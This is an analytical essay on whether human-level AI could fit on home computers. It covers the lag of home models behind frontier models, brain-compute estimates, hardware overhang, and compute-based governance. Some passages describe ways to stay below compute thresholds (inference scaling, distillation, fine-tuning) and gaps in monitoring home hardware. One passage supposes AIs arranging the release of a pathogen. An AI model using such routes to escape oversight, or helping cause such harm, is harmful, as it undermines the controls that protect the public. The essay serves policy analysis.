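In February 2026 Alibaba introduced Qwen 3.5 Flash, a sparse model with 35 billion weights that uses 3 billion at a time. With four-bit weights, a cache for 8,000 tokens and the usual overhead, it needs about 26 GiB of memory, so it fits on a 32-gigabyte card. Epoch AI scored the version on Alibaba's own servers at 144.9 on its Capabilities Index.

According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.6 in March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.1 that April, so the strongest systems had reached the same level ten or eleven months earlier. The score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, so the true lag could be from under seven months to about fourteen. This is consistent with the August 2025 study and does not clearly show that the lag has changed.

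The index also shows where the lag came from. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out, the best closed model scored 156.6 and the best open-weight model of any size scored 148.2, a gap of 8.4 points. The need to fit on a home card added another 3.3 points. On these figures, most of the lag for home users comes from the lead of closed developers, and less than a third comes from the small memory of home computers.

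Alibaba's models also give a rough check of the densing law. In July 2025 its best open model had 235 billion weights and scored 145.8. Seven months later, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored about the same with less than a sixth as many weights. The law predicts a four- to fivefold reduction over that time, so progress here was slightly faster than that.

Google released another candidate for home use, Gemma 4 31B, in April 2026. It needs about 24 GiB of memory, so it also fits on a 32-gigabyte card, but Epoch AI had not given it an index score by late May. If the lag has stayed at ten or eleven months, the best home models of October 2026 should be about as good as the leading systems of late 2025.

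Phones are further behind, and the evidence for them is weaker. Hunyuan-4B takes up about 2.3 gigabytes at four bits, so it fits easily on a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory. The venture investor Tunguz wrote that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. He based this on HumanEval, a single test of short programming exercises, which provides little evidence about other abilities. He also claimed that models as good as the leading ones run on a laptop within three to four months. That is close to the lag for open-weight models of any size, most of which are too large for any laptop.

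| Model | Device | Released | Test result | When a leading system had done as well or nearly so | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 GB card | July 2025 | 74% on GPQA Diamond | December 2024 (o1, 75%) | 7 months |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, updated version | 32 GB card | July 2025 | 53 on the Artificial Analysis index | December 2024 (o1, 52) | 8 months |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32 GB card | February 2026 | 144.9 on the Capabilities Index | March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6) | 11 months |
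| Hunyuan-4B | Phone | August 2025 | 61% on GPQA Diamond | September 2024 (o1-mini, 62%) | 11 months |
| Hunyuan-4B | Phone | August 2025 | 52% on MMLU-Pro | By February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, 70%) | At least 17 months |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Phone | April 2026 | Equal to GPT-4o on HumanEval, according to Tunguz | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 23 months |

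## Could human-level AI fit on one home computer?

Nobody has written a human-level program, so estimates of the hardware it needs are based on either the brain or today's large language models. Estimates based on the brain range from less than one gaming card to a million data-centre chips. The largest downloadable language models need many gaming cards, and they are not human-level.

### The case for one gaming card

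Steven Byrnes, who favours a low estimate of the brain's computing, argued in early 2023 that a gaming PC could probably run human-level AI. He defines human-level as able to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, a much higher standard than matching an ordinary person. He gave a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090 could run such an AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both figures are for a program that developers have had about three years to make efficient. The first version might need far more computing power.

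Byrnes treats the brain's own computing as an upper limit and calculates it much as Carlsmith did, but with lower inputs:

- The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Carlsmith allowed up to 10¹⁵, but Byrnes thinks the higher count treats all neurons as if they had as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex.
- At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second in total.
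- One operation is enough for each signal, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100.

The total is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090's peak is 8.3 × 10¹³.

Byrnes bases the single operation on a model of the cortex in which clusters of synapses carry out simple logical steps, such as "fire if all of these inputs are active". He compares a synapse to a transistor, which takes dozens of numbers to describe exactly but works as a switch in a digital chip. He concedes that synapses probably do other things too.

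He still considers 10¹⁴ very conservative, because a program that did the brain's job in a way that suits a chip might need only a hundredth as much. He admits he has no justification for that factor. In December 2025 he gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. A perfect software imitation of it strained a PC with a thousand times its clock rate, although cruder imitations had run the same games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s.

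Learning may need much more computing than this. The researcher known as davidad estimates about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He says his figure would be a lot lower without learning and memory, which seem to involve complicated changes inside each small part of a neuron. Those changes are too slow to affect a passing thought, but they can affect what the brain learns from it. Byrnes can't treat this extra computing as needed only during training, because he considers learning on the job essential to human-level AI.

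### Ten gigabytes of memories

Byrnes's memory estimate differs more from the usual estimates than his speed estimate does. Moravec thought the brain held 100 terabytes. Byrnes originally estimated that it holds at most 10 gigabytes of learned information. That is about 100 billion bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

He started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guessed that its 175 billion weights would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that they held a hundred times as much vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as any person has. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 gigabyte. It seems to occupy about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 can hold that much in memory and could read all of it a hundred times a second.

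Someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes thought that rate was, if anything, too high. But one commenter objected that the GPT-3 comparison is circular because it assumes GPT-3 already stored everything a human command of language requires, which is the hardest part of the question.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. The first concerns Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That is around 3 gigabytes of compressed text and possibly much more, so Byrnes raised his limit for the brain to 100 gigabytes. He kept his probabilities, because he had already allowed for errors of this size. At the new limit, most of the memories wouldn't fit on a 24-gigabyte card and would have to be stored elsewhere in the PC. This might work, because people often can't recall something until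 a hint brings it back, which suggests that most memories play no part in any given thought. A program with the same property could leave them in slower storage until it needed them.

The second correction is that a brain needs room for learning as well as for what it already knows. A learner may have to track a huge number of weak hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Byrnes guesses that this extra store matters for less than 1% of the brain's signals, but a home computer would still need space for it.

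Byrnes also listed ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale. He also worries that there are problems nobody has thought of, and that he is confused about memory, in which case the AI would need 10 to 100 terabytes.

His first worry could easily come true, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from larger computers. Byrnes is confident that AI on von Neumann's level needs important new ideas, so his 75% applies to a kind of program that doesn't exist yet, and we can't infer much from it about how big a human-level language model would be. That may explain why Metaculus forecasters' estimates were so far from his at the time. Their median estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI, five years after it is first demonstrated,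 was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of about 3,600 RTX 4090s. Byrnes suspected that they were picturing bigger versions of existing models.

### Why Cannell thinks one card is too few

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, agrees that about 10¹⁴ signals a second cross the brain's synapses, but disputes that a gaming card could process them that fast. A card gets near its peak speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, in which almost every entry matters. The brain's wiring is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the neurons around it.

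A programmer could store the missing connections as zeros. By Cannell's estimate this makes the grid at least ten times as large, and the card would have to work through it 100 times a second:

10¹⁴ synapses × 10 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

That is about 1,200 times the RTX 4090's ordinary peak, or 100 times its speed on very low-precision numbers. The program could instead skip the zeros and fetch only the connections it needs. It would then read about one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes a second, so the program would need 100 cards.

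A hundred cards would be fast enough but would not have enough memory to hold the network. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips are needed, also based on memory capacity rather than computing speed. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's argument similarly estimated 960 data-centre cards, which would cost about $24 million.

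Cannell thinks his thousand chips could run about a thousand minds at once, since the minds could all share one stored copy of the network. That averages one chip per mind, which is close to Byrnes's answer. But a household couldn't run one mind on one chip, because even a single mind needs the whole network in memory. It could rent a share of the cluster over the internet, so on Cannell's view, ordinary people could afford human-level AI long before they could run it on their own hardware.

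### What Byrnes and Cannell disagree about

Cannell accepts that the brain probably stores much less information than 10¹⁴ bytes, but argues that this doesn't help, because compact storage requires more computation. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but it has to use all its weights to work out what is at any one point. An indexed table of the same scene needs far more memory, but looking up a point takes only a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain is more like the table, so compressing it into 10 gigabytes would greatly increase the number of operations it needs.

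Byrnes replies that GPT-3 shows no sign of this trade-off. GPT-3 is more compact than the tenth of the cortex that handles similar material, so Cannell's argument implies that it should need more computation. By Byrnes's estimates, it needs about a tenth as much. He puts GPT-3 at about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and that part of the cortex at 10¹³ operations a second, or 3 × 10¹² in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought.

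This comparison is very loose, because nobody knows whether a token equals a thought. Byrnes meant his figure to include the work of adjusting GPT-3's weights. Including that work raises the usual count to about 10¹² operations and shrinks the advantage from tenfold to threefold. GPT-3 was also much less capable than a person, and if it would have to be far larger to match one, the brain might have the advantage instead.

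Byrnes and Cannell mainly disagree about whether people are capable because their brains are large networks or because of how they learn. Byrnes thinks people outdo language models mainly at tasks they don't yet know how to do, and credits the brain's learning methods for this. If he is right, a small network with the right methods might be enough for human-level AI. Cannell points to experiments in which activity in the brain's language areas resembled the inner workings of language models. He concludes that the two compute much the same thing, and that the brain does it with a larger, sparser circuit that uses less energy. Byrnes answers that such experiments could also find a resemblance between the brain and a cruder network that happened to learn similar features, so they can't show that the brain and language models use the same methods.

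Later home models give some support to Byrnes. Qwen 3.5 Flash has a fifth as many weights as GPT-3 and is far more capable, so GPT-3 was much larger than its abilities required. Li's evidence that facts don't compress as well as reasoning gives Cannell little support, because a 40-billion-weight model's limit of 10 to 20 gigabytes of facts is already as much as Byrnes first thought a person stores. Neither result shows whether a small network can learn new kinds of work as people do, which is what the two men disagree about.

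### A home computer from 1995?

Yudkowsky guessed much lower than either of them. He said he would not be surprised if human researchers eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to come close. He also said a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a processor Intel introduced in 1982. Byrnes knew of no written derivation for either claim.

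The 286 in particular may be too limited for human-level AI. It can address only 16 megabytes of memory, less than a tenth of even Landauer's low estimate of what a person learns in a lifetime. One critic noted that it couldn't keep up with even a few operations on every pixel of live video.

Paul Christiano offered a better argument for taking low figures seriously. A program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess better than any person, though people once thought the game used the full power of the human mind. By Byrnes's rough count, such a program needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Science surely makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but Christiano thought it unclear how much better. He thought a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could conceivably outdo human scientists. These arguments don't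 give a date, and Yudkowsky's own timescale makes the 1995 computer irrelevant to what people will own in the next few decades.

### The case against, in dollars per hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, came to a very different conclusion. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders had studied the physics of transistors before he joined OpenAI. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They got this by multiplying ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The first was a 60% chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms, and the third was a 16% chance that running the equivalent of one person costs less than $25 an hour.

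The 16% depends mainly on a high estimate of how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and multiplied this by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. They based that factor on the network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed to imitate a single neuron. They then multiplied by another 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire, which gave 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

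They based their prices on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, and assumed it did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The cheapest listed rental in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, but they assumed very large orders would get a rate of $2.50. At that price, enough computing to match a brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Electricity alone would cost $100,000 an hour for the higher estimate of the brain's computing.

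They treated ten possible computing requirements as equally likely, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more, rather than assuming that AI must match the brain. They also expected hardware to become 10 to 100 times cheaper. Combining the two distributions gives the 16%. They seem to have counted every combination that costs exactly $25 as a failure. Counting those as successes would raise the total to about 26%, which shows how coarse the calculation is.

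The next table checks the assumptions against the launch price of a gaming card, the RTX 5090. A card that runs constantly for three years costs about 8 cents an hour, plus roughly 10 cents for electricity. The assumed speed is half the card's peak on 4-bit numbers without skipping zeros, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The table leaves out memory and the rest of the computer.

| Computing required | FLOP/s | Hourly cost at the 2023 assumption | Hourly cost on RTX 5090s |
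|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | $0.25 | $0.02 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | $0.20 |
| Cannell's dense version of the brain | 10¹⁷ | $250 | $20 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $20,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | $2.5 million | $200,000 |

Computing on the gaming card costs about a twelfth of the 2023 assumption, partly because the card uses shorter numbers. That is a large drop, but the brain estimates in the table differ by a factor of ten million. Computing was already cheap enough in 2023 if Carlsmith is right, but is still almost a thousand times too expensive if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right.

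If the high estimates of the computing power needed are right, faster hardware progress would not put human-level AI on a home computer either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected price-performance to grow by 27% a year, or about 38-fold in fifteen years. Epoch AI's figure for recent data-centre chips, a doubling every 1.7 years, would give about 450-fold growth over the same period. Even then, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would cost over $500 an hour.

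Their $25-an-hour standard also allows much more expensive hardware than almost any household would buy. Cannell's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s costs $20 an hour, just under that limit, but takes about 120 cards, which cost around $240,000 in total. An employer might pay that to replace a worker who costs $25 an hour, particularly if the machine works day and night.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were almost certain that if human-level AI becomes cheap by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than the brain. A call-centre AI, for example, doesn't need a sense of smell. The evidence on this point since 2023 counts against the low probability they gave to cheap human-level AI. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

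Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which also accounts for the number of tokens an answer takes, estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, the same range as in *The Price of Progress*. At that rate, a hundred-thousandfold fall would take five to seven years, so a program that cost $2.5 million an hour when developers invented it in 2036 could cost $25 an hour by 2043. Nobody has seen that rate hold through a hundred-thousandfold fall in the cost of a fixed ability, but 16% looks too low if the algorithms arrive several years before the deadline.

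### A model with a trillion weights

Large language models give a more concrete idea of what present methods require. Take an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion weights. At the 0.54 bytes per weight that Epoch AI uses for home models, its weights take up

1.05 × 10¹² × 0.54 bytes ≈ 567 gigabytes

A card with 32 gigabytes holds about an eighteenth of the weights, so the owner needs 18 cards, or about 20 to leave room for the cache and other software. Eighteen RTX 5090s cost about $36,000 at their launch price. At Nvidia's rating of 575 watts each, they draw over 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary household socket can supply. Five DGX Spark desktop computers would also hold the weights, for about $20,000.

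The model's speed depends on how many of its weights it reads for each token. If it read all of them, and the cards worked one after another, each on its own part of the model, reading 567 gigabytes would take about a third of a second, so the model would produce about three tokens a second. Dividing every step among all the cards would be faster, but they would have to exchange results constantly. A sparse model that uses 3% of its weights for each token reads only 17 gigabytes, which allows up to 105 tokens a second on the gaming cards and 16 on the desktop computers.

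The same sparse model could even run on one ordinary PC that kept the weights on a fast solid-state drive. If the drive read 14 gigabytes a second, each token would take about 1.2 seconds. A reasoning model that wrote 20,000 tokens before answering would need almost seven hours, so whether one home computer is enough depends partly on how long the owner is willing to wait.

To run the model at full speed on one card, developers would have to shrink it 26-fold, to 40 billion weights. That would take about 15 months if the densing law held for everything the model can do. Waiting instead for memory per dollar to rise eighteenfold would take 28 to 34 years at the past rate for data-centre cards.

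Epoch AI suspects that a model with too few weights can't have strong general abilities as an agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself), however developers distil it. It also finds heavily distilled models more brittle. Nobody knows whether the minimum for human-level work is above or below 40 billion weights. For language models, this question matters more than any estimate of the brain, and answering it would take a human-level model.

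### Long reasoning and many agents

Even if a human-level model fits on one card, it may not perform at its best there. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Training is a one-time expense, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of each use.

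Ord based his estimate on charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. On a mathematics competition, using a hundred times more computation to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times more training to match the gain from a hundred times more computation when answering. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence. The charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axis, and training methods have probably improved since.

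Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often require more steps, but expects the cost of any particular task to fall quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score.

If a 40-billion-weight model could do the same work on a home computer with an RTX 5090, at its limit of 83 tokens a second, generating 43 million tokens would take six days and 5 million would take 17 hours.

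But the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold over the eight months, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more. The higher price per token may mean that the model is larger. Epoch AI notes that reasoning in fewer steps might require larger models. If so, developers may find it hard to provide what a home computer needs, which is a small model that also reasons briefly.

Home computers may not catch up with data centres even as reasoning gets cheaper, because large customers can spend the savings on harder problems. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that companies' total spending on AI was rising even as the price of generating text fell, according to Ramp, which tracks business expenses. If prices fall at the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years. By then, companies with large budgets will be paying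 for tasks that no home computer could finish in a reasonable time.

Data centres can also run many copies of a model on one problem. A gaming card can run only a few, because each copy needs its own cache even though they all share the same weights. With a 20-billion-weight model and Epoch AI's allowance for 8,000 tokens of text per copy, a 32-gigabyte card has room for two copies, or just one at 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones.

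How much the extra copies help depends on the task. A search for a security flaw or a mathematical proof divides easily into separate attempts. A home computer making a hundred attempts one after another would take up to a hundred times as long as a data centre running a hundred copies at once. Drafting a contract or explaining a test result usually takes only one copy. For such work, the owner of a human-level home computer would lose little by not having a data centre.

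## What follows if the hardware is already there when the software arrives?

If the software for human-level AI arrives while suitable hardware is still expensive, only a few such systems can run at first. If it arrives long after the hardware has become cheap, whoever has the program can run it on a huge number of machines at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the phrase in its title for the second case, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives, and the hardware's owners can start using it for that immediately.

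Researchers also use the term in other ways. The LessWrong forum post *taboo compute overhang* reports that when its writer asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The post argues that this meaning is useless because how much hardware is enough depends on the methods available. For forecasting, it recommends asking how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted to.

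### How many copies could run on the first day?

Suppose consumers own 10 million gaming cards, and each card can run one copy of a human-level program at human speed. On the day all the owners get the program, 10 million copies could start work. Running all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as 42 million people with 40-hour jobs. If each copy needed 100 cards, there would be only 100,000 copies, working as many hours as 420,000 people.

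If the software arrives ten years later and price-performance doubles every two and a half years, new cards at the same price will be 16 times as fast. The table assumes that every owner has bought a new card and that the number of cards has stayed the same.

| Of the original cards, one copy needs | Copies if the software arrives now | Copies if it arrives in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 160 million |
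| 100 | 100,000 | 1.6 million |

The owners could instead run the original number of copies 16 times as fast. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), argued that if software delays AI, the hardware may be able to run it far faster than human speed by the time the software is ready.

Slower growth in memory would probably reduce these gains. At the past growth rate for data-centre cards, a dollar would buy only about two and a half times as much memory after ten years. If a copy needs 100 cards at the start because of its memory, it would still need about 40 ten years later, and the cards could run 250,000 copies instead of 1.6 million. The speed of a single copy usually depends on memory bandwidth, which would grow six- to eightfold.

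Home cards are also hard to combine. A copy that needs 100 cards can't easily run across 100 homes, because the cards would have to exchange results constantly over slow connections. And 10 million owners would each have to decide to run the program, whereas a single company can switch a whole data centre to it. The larger overhang is therefore probably in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 have enough memory for 33 to 171 million agents, which gives an idea of the overhang's size if a human-level model needs about as much memory as today's most advanced ones.

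### Why a software bottleneck suggests a faster transition

In October 2010 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg gave a talk called "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity". They began with an argument that they found in the work of Moravec and others:

- Moore's law will lead to cheap computers as powerful as the brain by, for example, 2040.
- Human-level AI will follow within 30 years.
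- Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an increasing pace.

Critics such as Lanier usually dispute the middle step. Shulman and Sandberg asked how the transition would differ depending on whether these critics are right. Sandberg summarized their answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough machine. The first one will take up most of the computing power they have, so they can't run many more copies until they get more hardware. An intelligence explosion would at first go no faster than hardware improves.

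If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving beyond the human level while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find these, they will have far more computing power than one AI needs. They could immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions, and set them to work on better AI, so the transition could be very sudden.

People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early, gradual transition, and pessimists should expect a late, sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth transition.

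They argued that software was the bottleneck because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally dramatic improvement in AI. They suspected that AI research depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. In their example, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

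But this also makes a sudden transition less likely. If extra researchers add little, a million copies of an AI researcher would run into the same limit. Faster copies would help more, since they could get through a sequence of steps sooner, but they would still have to wait for experimental results.

A late but smooth transition also seems more plausible now than it did in 2010. Shulman and Sandberg were considering a breakthrough after a long period of disappointing results. Instead, developers have released a series of increasingly capable models, which already use the hardware that a human-level model would run on. If a model just below human level were already running on millions of chips, replacing it with a human-level one would be a smaller change. Developers also need large computers to train their models, so when the software arrives depends partly on hardware. A sharp jump could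 still happen if somebody found a method that needed far less computation, because the chips running older models could then run many more copies of the new one.

### Is it safer if the software comes early?

Sandberg thought a sudden transition would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, researchers would have little time to make the AI systems safe, and developers would be tempted to cut corners to be first. He found problems with each remedy he considered. Researchers could try to remove the software bottleneck early, but if that were easy, somebody would already have done it. Governments could slow Moore's law, but he doubted that anyone would want to. Scientists could try to emulate a brain first, which he expected to depend more on hardware. But if neuroscience delayed them, spare hardware would accumulate just as it would for AI.

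In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used the overhang as an argument for getting AGI soon. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. If AGI arrived early, there would be less spare hardware, making a slow transition more likely. Coordination also seemed easier if AGI came early. A slow transition would give people time to adapt to AI and learn from experience how to make it safe.

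The most direct reply is *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that using up the spare hardware wouldn't guarantee a gradual transition. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might still invent algorithms and chips that soon made thousands of faster AI systems possible. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI may have a lot of room to become more efficient. Training would also create its own overhang, because the chips that trained the AI could then run many copies of it.

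If Anyone Builds It also calls Altman's argument a hollow excuse, because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. His motives don't determine whether the argument is right. But if trying to get AI early also leads companies to build more data centres, an early arrival may not mean a smaller overhang.

Byrnes objects that if one gaming PC can run human-level AI, as he thinks likely, the overhang already exists and developers can't avoid it by hurrying. When he wrote in early 2023, people had apparently bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly for gaming PCs. His objection depends on his low estimate of the computing required. Even if that estimate is right, the overhang is still growing, and 10 million possible copies of the AI would be harder to deal with than 130,000. Hurrying could therefore still limit the overhang.

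### What would the owners of large machines still have?

The first human-level program may need far more computing power than a home computer has. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers improve AI mainly by letting it compute longer for each task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could later run millions of copies of it. If each task took 100 times as much computation, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

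The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people whose work they could do. In that case, Ord points out, researchers could study the systems and show them to world leaders before the systems transformed society. The delay might be short, though. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a hundredfold fall would take two to three years.

AI companies have spent heavily on chips since 2023, but they buy chips to use them, so not all of that capacity would be idle when a new program arrived. A company could still replace an old model with a better one on the same chips. By AI Impacts' definition, the spending therefore adds to the overhang even if every chip is busy. Most gaming cards, by contrast, are idle for much of the day.

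Large machines would also stay ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes two effects of needing less computation for the same result. The "access effect" gives more people an ability that only large developers had before. The "performance effect" lets everyone, including large developers, do more with the computing power they have. Large developers would therefore discover a dangerous ability first, and would have moved further ahead by the time smaller developers had it. On recent benchmarks, models that run on home computers have matched the leading models' scores six months to a year later, so large developers would have roughly that long to prepare defences.

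Byrnes doubts that this lead would protect people. He thinks one or a few AIs as good at science as von Neumann could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new pandemic pathogen, even if data centres had more capable ones. The companies with stronger AI might also fail to protect everyone else because they can't coordinate, attack is easier than defence, or they don't try. He cites as a precedent that governments have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although many clever people work in government.

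### Do limits on computing power still work?

Most rules that depend on computing power apply to training. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order used 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found none that places an obligation on inference. It describes them as still useful for identifying models that might be highly capable, but they don't govern what people do with a model after training.

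Ord gives a rule of thumb for how far inference can undermine such a threshold. Multiplying the computation used for each answer by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its training computation by 10⁰·⁷, or five. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that used 10,000 times more computation per answer would therefore perform like one trained with

10²⁴ × 10⁰·⁷ˣ⁴ ≈ 10²⁷ operations

That is above both thresholds, although its training was below both. Many methods stop helping long before that point, but Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Home users would benefit less, because an answer that normally takes a minute would take a week, so he expects open-weight models to become less useful, and less dangerous, if they need this much inference.

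*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to stay below a threshold. Developers can distil a stronger model or fine-tune an existing one (train it further for a particular purpose). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

Governments could also try to monitor inference. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), they could require cloud companies to track customers who use unusually large amounts of it. This would probably work less well than monitoring large training runs, and it would be more intrusive because the companies would have to learn what their customers were doing. It also wouldn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

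The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty most clearly. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 data-centre chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Home computers are well within these limits today. A card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need over three years at peak speed to reach the monitoring threshold.

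But Scher and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate:

- What takes 16 H100s today would take one in two and a half years.
- An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train for it without monitoring.

Eventually, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. They therefore want to ban research that would make AI more efficient, and to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. If a finished model could do catastrophic harm, their proposed treaty would have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive.

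In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building a security processor into data-centre chips that could prove what the chips had done or block forbidden uses. They think governments could probably exempt home computers, because anyone collecting enough gaming cards to replace a data centre would attract attention, and a few cards would be of little use without the weights of a powerful model. If small numbers of cards did turn out to be dangerous, restricting new sales would achieve little, because recalling the cards people already own would be impractical.

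Their case depends on keeping the weights of powerful models secret, which developers don't consistently do. The best open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. A government that wanted to exempt home computers would therefore have to prevent dangerous models from being released or stolen. Byrnes expects the weights of such models to reach the dark web sooner or later.

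Secrecy would protect even less if people could train such models themselves. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. A comparable estimate of this ratio for AI, apparently based on language models, was several hundred million. If a future program learned as efficiently as a person and ran at human speed on one gaming card, 240 cards could train it in a month, provided they could divide the work evenly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, excludes consumer cards from its analysis and leaves open whether people could use them to break such an agreement.
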